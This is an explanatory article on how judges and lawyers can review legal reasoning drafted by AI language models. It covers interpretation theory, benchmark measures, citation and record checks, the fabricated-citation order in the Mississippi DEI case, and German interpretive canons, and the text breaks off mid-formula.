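# How people can evaluate legal reasoning written by AI

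## What a reviewer of AI legal reasoning has to judge

Legal reasoning applies legal sources to the facts of a case to answer a question about someone's rights or duties. Lawyers and judges set out their reasoning in memoranda, court filings and judgments so that other people can check it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write all these kinds of text. Courts that allow this expect a person, here called the reviewer, to check the result before anyone relies on it. The reviewer might be a judge reading a clerk's draft or a lawyer about to sign a brief. In England and Wales, under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges are personally responsible for material that goes out in their name, whatever tool helped to write it.

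A survey gives some idea of how often American federal judges use AI. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 active judges and received 112 responses in December 2025. More than 60% of them had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, and only 1.8% (two judges) used AI to draft documents filed in cases. Judges reported somewhat more use by their clerks and other staff, though some did not know what their staff did.

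These figures are rough because fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges answered, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. The answers are also not fully consistent, since 51% said they do not use AI in their work but only 38.4% marked "never" for every tool on the list. The survey did not include practising lawyers. Still, AI text does reach judges' chambers, and some of it is bad. One judge told the researchers that a clerk, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memorandum on a question she had already researched, and ten of the eleven cases in it were fake. Two judges have acknowledged that staff used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, according to the news site PYMNTS, which cites Reuters.

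### The parts of a piece of legal reasoning

Suppose a court deadline falls on a Sunday and a party files its papers on Monday. The question is whether the filing is on time. The rule is the provision that sets the deadline and any provision or precedent about deadlines that fall on a day when the court is closed. Someone then has to interpret the rule, for example by deciding whether "day" means a calendar day or a working day. The facts include when the papers reached the court. Applying the interpreted rule to the facts leads to the conclusion that the filing is timely or late.

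Students in common-law countries, where much of the law comes from court decisions, learn to write up legal reasoning in the order issue, rule, application, conclusion, or IRAC. *MASLegalBench* (2025), a test set for AI systems, uses the Sunday deadline example to explain the method. IRAC has no separate step for interpretation, which usually ends up in the application. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that it also has no step for the facts, and they use it only to organize their discussion because real legal argument is far more complicated. Much of any trial is spent establishing what happened, and training on legal texts does not help a model determine whether a person was in a certain place at a certain time.

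The IRAC order is also neater than actual legal reasoning. *LEGO* (2026), a paper on a legal reasoning system, describes a reasoner who moves back and forth between facts and norms, adjusting the reading of each until they reach a justified conclusion. A text with all four IRAC headings may therefore still skip the hardest step, which is arguing for what the rule means. A reviewer can check for that argument between the statement of the rule and its application.

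The parts of a legal argument can fail separately, and *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Legal experts commented on AI answers to the exam's writing task. When the models received only sample answers to imitate, the experts noted missing or incorrect statutes in 11 of 32 answers. When the models also received the correct statutes, the experts noted this problem in 6 of 36. But they noted weak application of the law to the facts about as often in both cases, in 10 of 32 answers and then 10 of 36. The numbers are small, and comments were available for only 104 of the 189 answers, but the results suggest that a reviewer who finds the right statute in an answer has learned little about whether the answer applies it well.

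### No vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the best-known example in the theory of legal interpretation, a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he argued that a general word such as "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which plainly includes a car, and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A judge can deduce what follows if a bicycle is a vehicle, but can't settle by deduction whether it is one. A good argument about a debatable case must therefore be, in Hart's words, "sound or rational without being logically conclusive".

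The American legal theorist Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was settled. In his reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought nobody could say whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads the exchange as a dispute over how much weight to give a rule's language versus its purpose and, more fundamentally, over how formal a legal system should be.

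In *Legal interpretation and AI*, Janeček and Sartor (2026) describe a child who wants to ride a small bicycle into a park where vehicles are banned. The park guard argues from ordinary language that a vehicle is anything that carries people, so the bicycle must stay out. The child argues from purpose that families should enjoy the park and a small bicycle disturbs nobody. Each relies on a canon of interpretation, a recognised type of argument for reading a legal text in a particular way. Competent lawyers could defend either result, but hardly anyone could defend a ruling that lets in an ordinary car because the driver finds the park convenient.

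A text can also reach a defensible conclusion on bad grounds. Its grounds are the sources, interpretive arguments and findings of fact it offers in support. Hart describes a judge who thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out three of its features (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) and treats them as the test in every context, whatever the social consequences. By that test a bicycle is not a vehicle, so the child may ride into the park. A reviewer who thinks children's bicycles belong in parks and looks only at the outcome will approve the decision, even though nothing in the rule or its purpose led the judge to choose those three features.

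### Why the grounds matter

The next child arrives in a battery-powered toy car. The test that let the bicycle in keeps the toy car out, because the car runs on land, carries a person and propels itself. The bad reasoning did no visible harm when applied to the bicycle, but it gives the wrong result for the toy car, or at least a result with no good reason behind it.

In common-law systems, the part of a precedent's reasoning that was necessary to the result binds lower courts. Continental systems have no formal rule of binding precedent, but Linna and Linna note that a consistent line of decisions from the higher courts carries great weight there too. An error in a court's reasons can therefore affect more later cases than an error in the result.

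A court also owes the losing party an explanation, partly because nobody can sensibly decide whether to appeal without knowing the reasons for the decision. A higher court needs reasons it can examine. Linna and Linna set a general requirement that every step in a legal decision be justifiable and open to scrutiny by the parties, through the appeal courts, and by the public. Judges have a duty to give judgment, so they cannot avoid this requirement in hard cases by declaring the law unclear. A correct guess with invented reasons would fail the requirement even if nobody disputed the outcome.

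### How a language model writes a legal text

A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges that the output is the combination of words the model predicts to be most likely, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer. Janeček and Sartor explain invented citations in the same way. Legal answers usually rely on some authority, and a model that has learned this pattern may complete it with a case that does not exist.

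Specialised legal products try to prevent this with retrieval. Before the model answers, the program searches a database of legal sources for passages that seem relevant and adds them to the user's question, so that the model can draw on real texts. The search can still miss things, because it uses a compressed version of the database and gives up some completeness for speed. If it misses an amendment that changed a statute last year, the answer may show no sign of the gap. The model can also misinterpret a genuine passage. Jaitley and colleagues say of legal tools in general that access to real cases helps against fake ones, but that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a court held, are harder to eliminate.

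Many current systems also work through a problem before they begin the visible answer. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, these "reasoning" models generate and compare several possible outcomes before selecting one, and they have become more common. The user often sees only a summary of this preliminary stage, or none of it. The reviewer gets the stated reasons, meaning the justification the system writes for the reader. These are distinct from the computation that produced the answer.

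### Four questions for the reviewer

Janeček and Sartor asked a chatbot, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, whether the park rule covers bicycles and children's bikes. The answer was fluent and quite sensible. According to it, much depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. Bicycles probably count if the concern is collisions with pedestrians, but probably not if it is noise and engine danger. The answer added that many traffic codes treat bicycles as vehicles and that many parks tolerate small children riding slowly. It ended with two readings, a "safe" one on which children's bikes are prohibited and a "most likely intent" one on which it depends. A reviewer has four questions to ask about an answer like this.

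A reviewer has to judge whether the sources are real and whether the text uses them correctly. The extracts that Janeček and Sartor print do not name a specific traffic code or park, so a reviewer would have to find the by-law and check whether it defines "vehicle". Even a genuine definition from a traffic code might be the wrong one, because a code written for roads does not necessarily apply to a rule about lawns and footpaths.

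A reviewer also has to judge whether the interpretation is methodically sound, which no citation checker can settle. The chatbot appealed to ordinary speech and to purpose, both of which lawyers recognise as canons of interpretation. Its "safe" reading, which advises assuming the worst, may keep a cyclist from being fined, but it is advice about risk and gives no reason to think that "vehicle" in this rule includes bicycles. That advice might be useful in a memorandum to a client, but it would be a mistake in a draft judgment.

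The reviewer must also ask whether the argument survives the best objection to it. The guard's argument from ordinary language contains no error, but it still loses if the argument from purpose is stronger. The guard could reply that a small child on a bicycle can knock over a smaller one, so perhaps the purpose of the rule counts against the bicycle too. A text that never considers this reply may be one-sided even if every sentence in it is accurate.

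Last, a reviewer has to judge whether the stated reasons produced the answer. A model might arrive at "prohibited" because the user's question hinted at it, and then write a plausible paragraph about pedestrian safety. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons reflect what caused the answer. Someone has to test the system to establish it, because even a careful reading of one text cannot.

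Good prose doesn't help a reviewer judge any of this, and may even make it harder. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's list of signs of AI-written work includes content that seems highly persuasive and well written but on closer inspection contains obvious substantive errors.

### Reviewing one text and evaluating a system

All four questions concern one text in one case. But researchers and buyers of legal software usually want to know how well a system performs across many cases before anyone uses it. They find out with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) notes that IRAC is increasingly common in benchmark design.

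One of them, *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), has legal experts define the elements that a good IRAC analysis of each case should contain. It then computes

$$\text{IRAC Recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{O_i}{R_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases, $R_i$ the number of elements in the experts' analysis of case $i$, and $O_i$ the number of those elements that the model's reasoning matches. If the experts list ten elements and the model supplies eight, the case scores 0.8, and the benchmark averages such scores over all cases. A system with an average of 0.8 may still have missed the one element on which a given case turns. The formula also takes nothing off for a false step that the model adds to the eight correct ones, although a second score in the same benchmark grades the logical coherence of the reasoning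 from A to C.

Many evaluations do not assess reasoning at all. Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, collected 140 papers on language models in law published since March 2023. Where the task was to predict a court's judgment, nearly 96% of the papers treated it as classification (choosing a label such as guilty or not guilty), and only a quarter included a reasoning task. Their main criticism is that such studies often overlook the institutions and working practices in which lawyers would use these tools. A deeper difficulty is that questions like the child's bicycle have no precisely defined correct answer to score against, as Janeček and Sartor observe. Benchmarks instead rely on decided precedents or on how persuasive human judges find the output, though a persuasive argument may be unsound.

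A benchmark result mainly helps a reviewer decide how suspicious to be and where, but it cannot replace the review. One impressive memorandum is also poor evidence that the system that wrote it is reliable. Someone evaluating a system can ask it the same question a hundred times, change a fact such as the rider's age, and count how often the answer changes. The reviewer of a single text often cannot do that, but has the case file and, in a contested case, the other side's argument.

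## Checking the authorities and the record

A reviewer who has the text and the case file can check the sources in a fixed order. The reviewer first checks whether each cited authority exists, then whether the quotations are exact and whether the passages support the propositions. Next, the reviewer checks whether each authority binds the court and is still good law, whether the text leaves out contrary authority, and whether its factual claims match the record. The early checks are quick, and a reviewer who finds an invented case has good reason to send the whole text back before starting the slow ones.

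A court order from Mississippi failed most of these checks. In October 2026 an appeals court had to decide what the failures meant for the judge's reasoning.

### The order in Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch

House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued, claiming the law violated free speech and was too vague. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal district judge, issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law while the court considers the case.

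*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the errors in Wingate's order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and listed as defendants two officials whom nobody had sued. It attributed four phrases to the act, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", that do not appear in it. It cited declarations (formal written statements of evidence) from four people who do not appear in the record. It also stated, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the act.

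The state's lawyers pointed out errors on 22 July, and the next day Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date. It still cited a case that does not exist. The newspaper Mississippi Today reported this within days, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, repeated it in *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025). In August Wingate nevertheless incorporated the corrected order into a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting block on the law, and the false citation reached the appeals court as part of it.

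In a letter that October for a Senate inquiry, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with an early draft. Someone then filed the draft by mistake before it had gone through the usual review in his chambers.

### From the citation to the passage

To find out whether a case exists, the reviewer searches a legal database or the court's own records, once by name and once by citation. Both searches are worth doing because an invented name can come with a page number that belongs to some other case. The Mississippi order cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 Fourth Circuit decision, at page 422 of volume 503 of the Federal Reporter's second series. The citation had every part of a real one, but The Volokh Conspiracy noted that no case seems to exist under that name or at that page. A failed search doesn't quite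 prove that a case was invented, since databases lack some unpublished decisions. The reviewer can then ask whoever wrote the text for a copy.

To check a quotation, the reviewer opens the official text and searches for the exact words. This takes seconds for a short statute and would have exposed all four phrases wrongly attributed to House Bill 1193. The search won't catch a bad paraphrase, however, and even an exact quotation can mislead if it comes from a dissent, describes an argument the court goes on to reject, or stops just before an exception.

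The support check means reading a cited source to see whether it supports the claim it is cited for. The reviewer writes down the proposition as the text states it and looks for the passage that establishes it, reading enough of the decision to know who won and on what facts. On the day that Wingate withdrew his order, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an unrelated opinion that misstated the outcomes of cases and contained fake quotations, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Cases with misstated outcomes are normally real, so looking them up in an index would not have revealed the errors, because an index of names and page numbers doesn't show what the court decided.

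Suppose a memorandum on the park rule cites a real decision for the proposition that a bicycle is a vehicle, and quotes it accurately. The reviewer reads the decision and finds that the court was applying a traffic code, which defined "vehicle" to include bicycles, to a cyclist who rode through a red light. The citation passes the checks for existence and quotation, but it gives little support for reading the park's by-law the same way. Careful reviewers may disagree about how little, but they would agree that the memorandum should have mentioned the traffic code.

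### Authorities that bind and authorities left out

A passage that supports the proposition may still carry little weight in the court hearing the case. The reviewer needs to know where the court that issued the decision stands in relation to that court, and what has happened to the decision since. Lawyers check this later history with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags any that reversed or overruled it. For a statute, they look up the amendments and the dates on which each version applied.

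*Cousins* would have been weak authority even if it had existed, because Mississippi is in the Fifth Circuit and Fourth Circuit decisions do not bind its courts, although a judge may find them persuasive. Wingate's injunction does exist, and a memorandum could accurately quote it to support the claim that parts of House Bill 1193 are probably unconstitutional. But the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction in October 2026, so it no longer has legal force.

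Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of court cases involving AI fabrications, told The Washington Times (2025) that the New Jersey errors were discovered after lawyers tried to cite the opinion as precedent elsewhere. A citator would not have flagged the opinion, because no court had yet criticised it. Citators can also miss a later decision that undermines a case without naming it, or a new statute that makes the case irrelevant.

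Omission is the hardest error to see because every check so far starts from something on the page, and the argument may even read better without the inconvenient case. In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Razeghi (2026) lists the loss of dissenting opinions among the things that typical use of language models in law currently misses. He also draws on automation research to distinguish accepting a machine's incorrect advice from failing to check because the machine gave no cue to do so. A reviewer who verifies every citation in a memorandum and then stops has made the second mistake if an uncited case decides the question.

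Finding that case requires a separate search, which should start from the legal question and use different words from the draft, because repeating the draft's search will tend to return the same cases. The reviewer can also follow the later history of the main authorities and read the dissents. Finding a contrary decision proves that the draft omitted it, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the draft omitted nothing. The search also takes time and has no clear stopping point.

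In a contested case, the other side has already identified some of the contrary arguments. The appeals court complained that Wingate had taken the plaintiffs' claims as true and barely considered the defendants' arguments, ignoring the point that several of the challenged provisions arguably only prohibit unlawful discrimination. A reviewer with the state's brief could have checked whether the draft answered each of its main arguments. An internal memorandum has no opposing brief, so its reviewer must look for the contrary arguments without that help.

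### The factual record

Readers have to compare factual claims with the case file. The complaint names the parties, the docket lists what they have filed, and the exhibits and transcripts contain the evidence. A legal database is little help here, because the facts can be invented even when every cited authority is real.

Most of the errors in the Mississippi order were of this kind. According to Wingate, the clerk had used Perplexity to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket", so the tool was summarising the case as well as helping to draft the order. Many warnings about AI in court concern invented precedents, and a reviewer thinking of those might have checked *Cousins* but not the list of plaintiffs. To catch errors about the record, a reviewer can simply mark each person, event and document the text relies on and look for it in the file. Checking the order's plaintiffs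 against the complaint would have shown that 11 of them did not appear there.

This check has a limit too, because a file contains unproven assertions as well as proven facts. The plaintiffs had said that certain teaching materials were "on the chopping block", and the panel faulted Wingate for assuming from this, without any legal analysis of his own, that a constitutional violation had occurred. A text can therefore report a genuine declaration accurately and still be wrong to treat it as established fact or to ignore opposing evidence.

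### Why the panel did not accept that the errors were "clerical"

The state asked Wingate to restore the original order to the public docket and explain what had happened. He refused on 1 August 2025. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he relied on his inherent authority and on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court correct clerical mistakes and errors arising from oversight or omission. He also pointed out that neither side had asked him to dissolve or modify the order.

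Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected to the word "clerical". Grassley (2025) noted that in another case assigned to Wingate, a lawyer had to explain under oath how non-existent authorities had got into a brief. Wingate replied that he had used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm certain information, not errors in "core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment on the merits".

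The word fits some of the mistakes, since anyone can copy a party's name from the wrong list. But other errors were in the grounds of the decision. The plaintiffs argued that the law was vague and restricted speech, and a court can hardly assess that argument without knowing which words the law contains. The three universities matter as well, because a party that wants a restraining order normally has to show that it will suffer irreparable harm without one, and programmes already cancelled would be evidence of harm.

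*5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one judge asked at oral argument whether the panel could confidently find that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different district judge. In a passage of the opinion reprinted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), Judge Jerry Smith wrote that Wingate had not explained why he included the false material if it had no bearing on his reasoning, or why the order was still justified after he removed it.

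Smith returned to this when he explained why the case needed a new judge. In a longer extract printed in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), he reasoned that Wingate had deleted the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand, which might already show that Wingate would have "substantial difficulty" setting aside views based on mistaken findings. Smith added that a judge would be tempted, after such an embarrassment, to prove that his first view had been right.

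It was therefore enough for the panel that Wingate had never shown how the result could stand without the fabrications, and the panel did not need to establish that they had caused it. Smith also found that Wingate had misread the law, so the decision does not establish that invented material is enough by itself to overturn an order. The criticism comes from only two of the three judges, because Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). The panel left open whether the law is constitutional, so Wingate's conclusion may still turn out to be partly right.

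A reviewer can ask Smith's second question about any text that has failed part of the source check. The reviewer strikes out every ground that failed and reads what is left. If the remaining grounds still support the conclusion, the author should be able to write out that shorter argument; otherwise, correcting the citations will not repair the text.

### How often the sources are wrong

The Washington Times reported in August 2025 that Charlotin's database contained nearly 250 cases worldwide. Four involved rulings by judges, including the ones from Mississippi and New Jersey, one from a state court in Georgia and one from India. Charlotin knew of others in Latin America that he had not been able to track down. That count is old, and more cases involving judges have appeared since. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an Oklahoma state judge who told an investigator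 that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist.

A count like this is a minimum, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported. Invented cases are easier to notice than real cases cited for something they do not say, so the database probably misses a larger share of the second kind. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the count does not give an error rate.

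To measure how often AI tools make errors, researchers have to ask them questions and check the answers. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research products this way and found hallucinations in roughly 17 to 34% of answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so their measure includes errors that would be missed by checking only whether the source exists. But they ran the tests in 2024, and the models behind such products have improved greatly since then, so the range should not be quoted as the error rate of current products.

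Even a much lower rate would leave work for the reviewer. If a tool gets a proportion $p$ of its answers wrong, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance that a text built on $n$ answers contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each answer had a hypothetical 2% chance of being wrong, and errors were independent, a memorandum relying on twenty answers would have about a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a tool that gets one point wrong will often get the next wrong too. The true figure could therefore be lower, with errors coming in clusters, so a reviewer who finds one has good reason to check the answers around it carefully.

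### What citation checkers and retrieval can take over

Software can do most of the lookups. A citation checker can compare every citation in a draft with a database, search the sources for the quoted words and report any warnings in a citator. People find these checks tedious and skip them when they are tired or trust the author. The reviewer still has to check whatever the program cannot find.

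Someone also has to run the program. Wingate wrote that his chambers normally used a cite-checking tool, itself partly based on AI, and that his clerks verified its work. The draft of 20 July reached the docket without that step. *Cousins* stayed in the corrected version. His letter does not mention the case, although the press had reported it three months earlier. The clerks may have gone through the errors on the state's list without checking the rest of the order again.

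Since then a second clerk has had to review every draft independently, and the final draft goes to the judge with a printout of each cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. This is a good defence against invented cases, because Westlaw has no such cases to print. The printouts also give the judge the text needed to check whether each case supports the draft, though someone still has to read it. Catching invented parties and declarations would require attaching the complaint and the filed declarations as well.

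When a tool uses retrieval, the reviewer still needs to check that each cited passage supports the proposition, though a link to the passage makes this quicker. A second model can compare the two and flag doubtful matches, which helps the reviewer decide what to read first. Its approval of a match is weaker evidence than a flag, because it may misread the passage in the same way as the first model.

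Checking for omissions is the task least suited to being left entirely to a program. A program can search for contrary decisions and may well find one that the reviewer would have missed. But if it uses the same database and similar search terms as the tool that wrote the draft, it is likely to miss the same cases.

### A declared scope of sources

A reviewer can more easily judge whether a source belongs in a text if the text's author has stated in advance which sources count. Razeghi uses the term "interpretive misplacement" for treating a model's reading as settled without a declared frame (the sources, limits of scope and normative commitments behind the reading). He proposes that systems state such limits openly, for example in a header that gives the jurisdiction, and supply provenance, the information a reader needs to find the supporting passages. If a system ties each citation to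 the declared scope, the reviewer can see which sources fall outside it and ask why they were cited.

For the Mississippi case, the scope might have consisted of the Constitution, House Bill 1193 as enacted, decisions of the Supreme Court and the Fifth Circuit, and the documents filed by 20 July 2025. *Cousins* would have stood out as a Fourth Circuit case before anyone looked it up. A program could have rejected the four declarations immediately, because the documents in a case file form a closed list. Broad categories give less protection. If the scope had included "decisions of any federal appeals court", *Cousins* would have appeared to belong, and only checking whether the case existed would have exposed it.

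A declared scope also limits the search for omitted authority. The reviewer can check whether the text addresses the Fifth Circuit's decisions on vague laws, which is easier than checking whether it has missed anything. But a badly drawn scope can hide an omission. If the scope of the memorandum on the park rule is limited to the by-law and dictionaries, it excludes any court decision on the by-law, yet every citation will still fall within the scope. The person responsible for the case should therefore set the scope before the system starts writing, because a model that declares its own scope afterwards can just describe the sources it happened to use.

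Razeghi offers his proposal as a conceptual argument and reports no new experiments, so how many errors it would help reviewers find remains unknown.

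## Interpreting codes and treaties in the civil-law tradition

A memorandum can cite the right section of a code, quote it exactly and still misread it. To judge the reading, a reviewer has to know which arguments about meaning lawyers accept in that legal system. Civil-law countries, whose main source of law is codes and other statutes, have long experience with this question, and German scholars have made it an academic subject. Courts don't always follow the theory taught in textbooks, and *Legal Methodology in Germany* (Zimmermann, 2022) notes that it describes the theory rather than judicial practice. The theory is still useful to a reviewer because it names the kinds of argument to look for and the evidence each one needs.

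### The four canons

In 1840 the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny named four elements of interpretation, which were grammatical, logical, historical and systematic. Today's list replaces logic with purpose and keeps the other three names. Rojas Amandi, a scholar of Savigny's theory, finds that Savigny treated purpose as part of the systematic method and wanted lawyers to use all four methods together. The best-known modern version of the list is by Karl Larenz, whose textbook on legal method first appeared in 1960.

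*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) reprints a passage from a German Federal Constitutional Court decision about holiday leave that uses two of the canons in neighbouring sentences. The court had to decide whether the state of Bremen's Leave Act covered postal workers, who then belonged to the administration of the United Economic Area (the joint American and British occupation zones) and not to Bremen.

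Grammatical interpretation relies on the meaning of the words, either in general usage or in the special usage of the provision. The court quoted section 1 of the act, which covered public-service bodies that had their seat in Bremen or operated there. To test such an argument, a reviewer reads the version of the statute in force at the relevant date and looks for a definition or technical meaning that differs from everyday usage. The reviewer also asks whether the words allow the opposing reading. Philipp Heck, another German jurist, wrote in 1914 of a core of meaning surrounded by a "halo", long before Hart described his penumbra. German textbooks now distinguish cases a word clearly covers, cases it clearly excludes and cases in doubt. In a doubtful case the words fit both readings, so a text that relies on wording alone gives no reason for its choice.

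In systematic interpretation, a lawyer argues from a provision's place in the statute and the wider legal order. The evidence is other provisions, so the reviewer has to read them and check whether they deal with the same subject and use the word in the same sense. One common argument is that a rule excludes whatever it does not mention, which works only if the legislature had a reason to mention the omitted matter. Lawyers also use maxims to resolve conflicts between rules, for example that a special rule prevails over a general one. A draft might rely on the familiar maxim that exceptions must be read narrowly, but Zimmermann reports that most German writers on method reject it.

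Historical interpretation relies on what the legislature intended. Evidence of that intention comes from bills, committee reports, debates and the earlier law that the legislature was keeping or changing. The Bremen court conceded that the deliberations never expressly mentioned postal workers, but found a statement in them that the act should apply to "all employees of the Bremen state territory". A reviewer should open the cited document, find out who made the statement and check whether the bill changed afterwards. In Larenz's view, the opinion of a single official or politician does not establish the legislature's intention.

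Objective-teleological interpretation argues from the purpose that the rule reasonably serves today, whatever its makers had in mind. In the Bremen case, a lawyer might have argued that people who work side by side in one city should have the same leave. This canon is popular in Germany and also the easiest to abuse. Zimmermann quotes a warning from a leading textbook by Rüthers, Fischer and Birk that people who claim to interpret "objectively" read their own preferences into the rule. A language model can write a plausible sentence about the purpose of almost any rule in seconds, so the reviewer should ask what establishes that purpose. Support usually has to come from the wording, the rest of the statute or its history, and if the draft offers none of these, the purpose is only an assertion.

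In the blog post *Can AI Really 'Interpret' the Law?*, Janeček proposes a limited role for language models in legal interpretation. A lawyer would write several competing readings of "no vehicles in the park", and the model would estimate how closely each relates to the original wording. Janeček regards this as a way to evaluate human interpretations and doubts that today's systems interpret law at all. Such a score could support a grammatical argument, since it reflects how people use language. A reviewer would learn little from it about what the legislature intended or whether the rule still makes sense when many people ride electric scooters in the park.

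### The dispute over ranking

The canons can support different readings of the same text. Scholars have proposed rules of priority and fixed sequences of steps, but Zimmermann finds that none has gained general recognition among German lawyers and that they hardly appear in court decisions. Judges weigh the arguments afresh in each case. They tend to give priority to a provision's wording when they consider it clear. When they don't, they often give priority to its purpose.

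Part of the disagreement is about whose purpose matters. Under the subjective theory, judges should look for the will of the historical legislature. The objective theory, dominant in Germany, treats that will as one piece of information among others, since a statute may be "wiser" than its drafters. Zimmermann thinks the labels are misleading because research can establish what a legislature intended, whereas the "will of the statute" is much harder to determine. He argues that a judge should at least begin with the historical intention and then openly justify any departure from it. That would also help a reviewer see where the draft moves from reporting the legislature's decision to revising it.

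The wording also sets the outer limit of interpretation. German lawyers say that a court going beyond the possible meaning of the words is developing the law, which needs further justification. Fuller's military truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, so a German judge who let it into the park as a memorial would be narrowing the rule to fit its purpose. The judge would have to show that this purpose requires an exception the rule lacks. Courts sometimes go further. In *Soraya*, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld awards of money for serious violations of personality rights, even though section 253 of the Civil Code generally barred compensation for non-material loss. Criminal law is stricter, and a court may not convict someone by extending an offence to a similar act that the wording of the offence does not cover. Calling such an extension "interpretation" in a draft hides the step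 that most needs an argument.

Some German critics thought the method was a façade. Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher, called interpretation the result of its own result. Josef Esser argued that judges choose whichever canon supports the outcome they already want. Lawyers still use the canons, but most writers now accept that interpretation leads to a defensible answer, not necessarily the only right one. Esser's criticism applies equally to a language model that produces an answer first and then selects a canon to support it. A reviewer can try writing a short argument for the opposite result from the same materials. If that is just as easy, the draft needs to explain why its preferred canon should prevail. For a complicated dispute, drawing the conflicting arguments as a graph may help.

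### Subsumption and the expert-opinion style

After settling what a rule means, a lawyer applies it to the facts one element at a time. German lawyers call this subsumption. German law students practise it constantly in a formal writing style called the *Gutachtenstil*, or expert-opinion style. For each element of a rule, the writer states a hypothesis, defines the element, applies the definition to the facts and draws a conclusion. Zimmermann thinks this training matters more in most faculties than general courses on method.

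Suppose a man takes his neighbour's bicycle, planning to return it, and brings it back after an hour's ride. An AI tool writes that he committed theft because he took someone else's bicycle without permission. But section 242 of the German Criminal Code also requires an intention to appropriate the thing unlawfully, which the draft never mentions.

In the expert-opinion style, the missing passage would begin with the hypothesis that the man intended to appropriate the bicycle. It would then define this intent as meaning to deprive the owner of the bicycle permanently and to treat it, at least for a time, as his own. The man planned to bring the bicycle back after an hour, so he did not intend to deprive the owner of it permanently and did not commit theft. Students also learn to check the other legal bases that might apply, which here leads to section 248b, a separate offence of using a vehicle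 or bicycle against the owner's will.

German judgments normally state the result first and the reasons after it. This order is easier to read, but it also makes a missing element easier to overlook, because the reader already knows the result. A reviewer can check such a draft by listing the elements and writing next to each one the definition and the facts that the draft supplies. The list has to come from the statute, because a list taken from the draft would omit whatever the draft omitted.

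A model may produce all four steps and still reason badly. It may define "intention to appropriate" as wanting to appropriate something, or repeat the facts and assert that the definition is met. The experts who marked AI answers to the Japanese bar exam often found that the models applied the law poorly even when given the right statutes. The layout makes an empty step easier to see, but the reviewer still has to read each step.

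### Checking the inference and the premises separately

The legal theorists Jerzy Wróblewski in Poland and Robert Alexy in Germany distinguished internal from external justification. A decision is internally justified if its conclusion follows from its premises, and externally justified if those premises are defensible.

The internal check is close to ordinary logic. If a rule has $n$ elements $E_1$ to $E_n$ and a legal consequence $R$, it has the form

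$$\forall x\,\big(E_1(x)\land E_2(x)\land\dots\land E_n(x)\rightarrow R(x)\big)$$

To conclude $R(a)$ for a particular person $a$, the writer must establish every element for that person. Establishing all but one isn't enough. When readers could doubt whether the facts satisfy an element $E_i$, the writer also needs a definition $D_i$ that connects them:

$$\forall x\,\big(D_i(x)\rightarrow E_i(x)\big),\qquad D_i(a)$$

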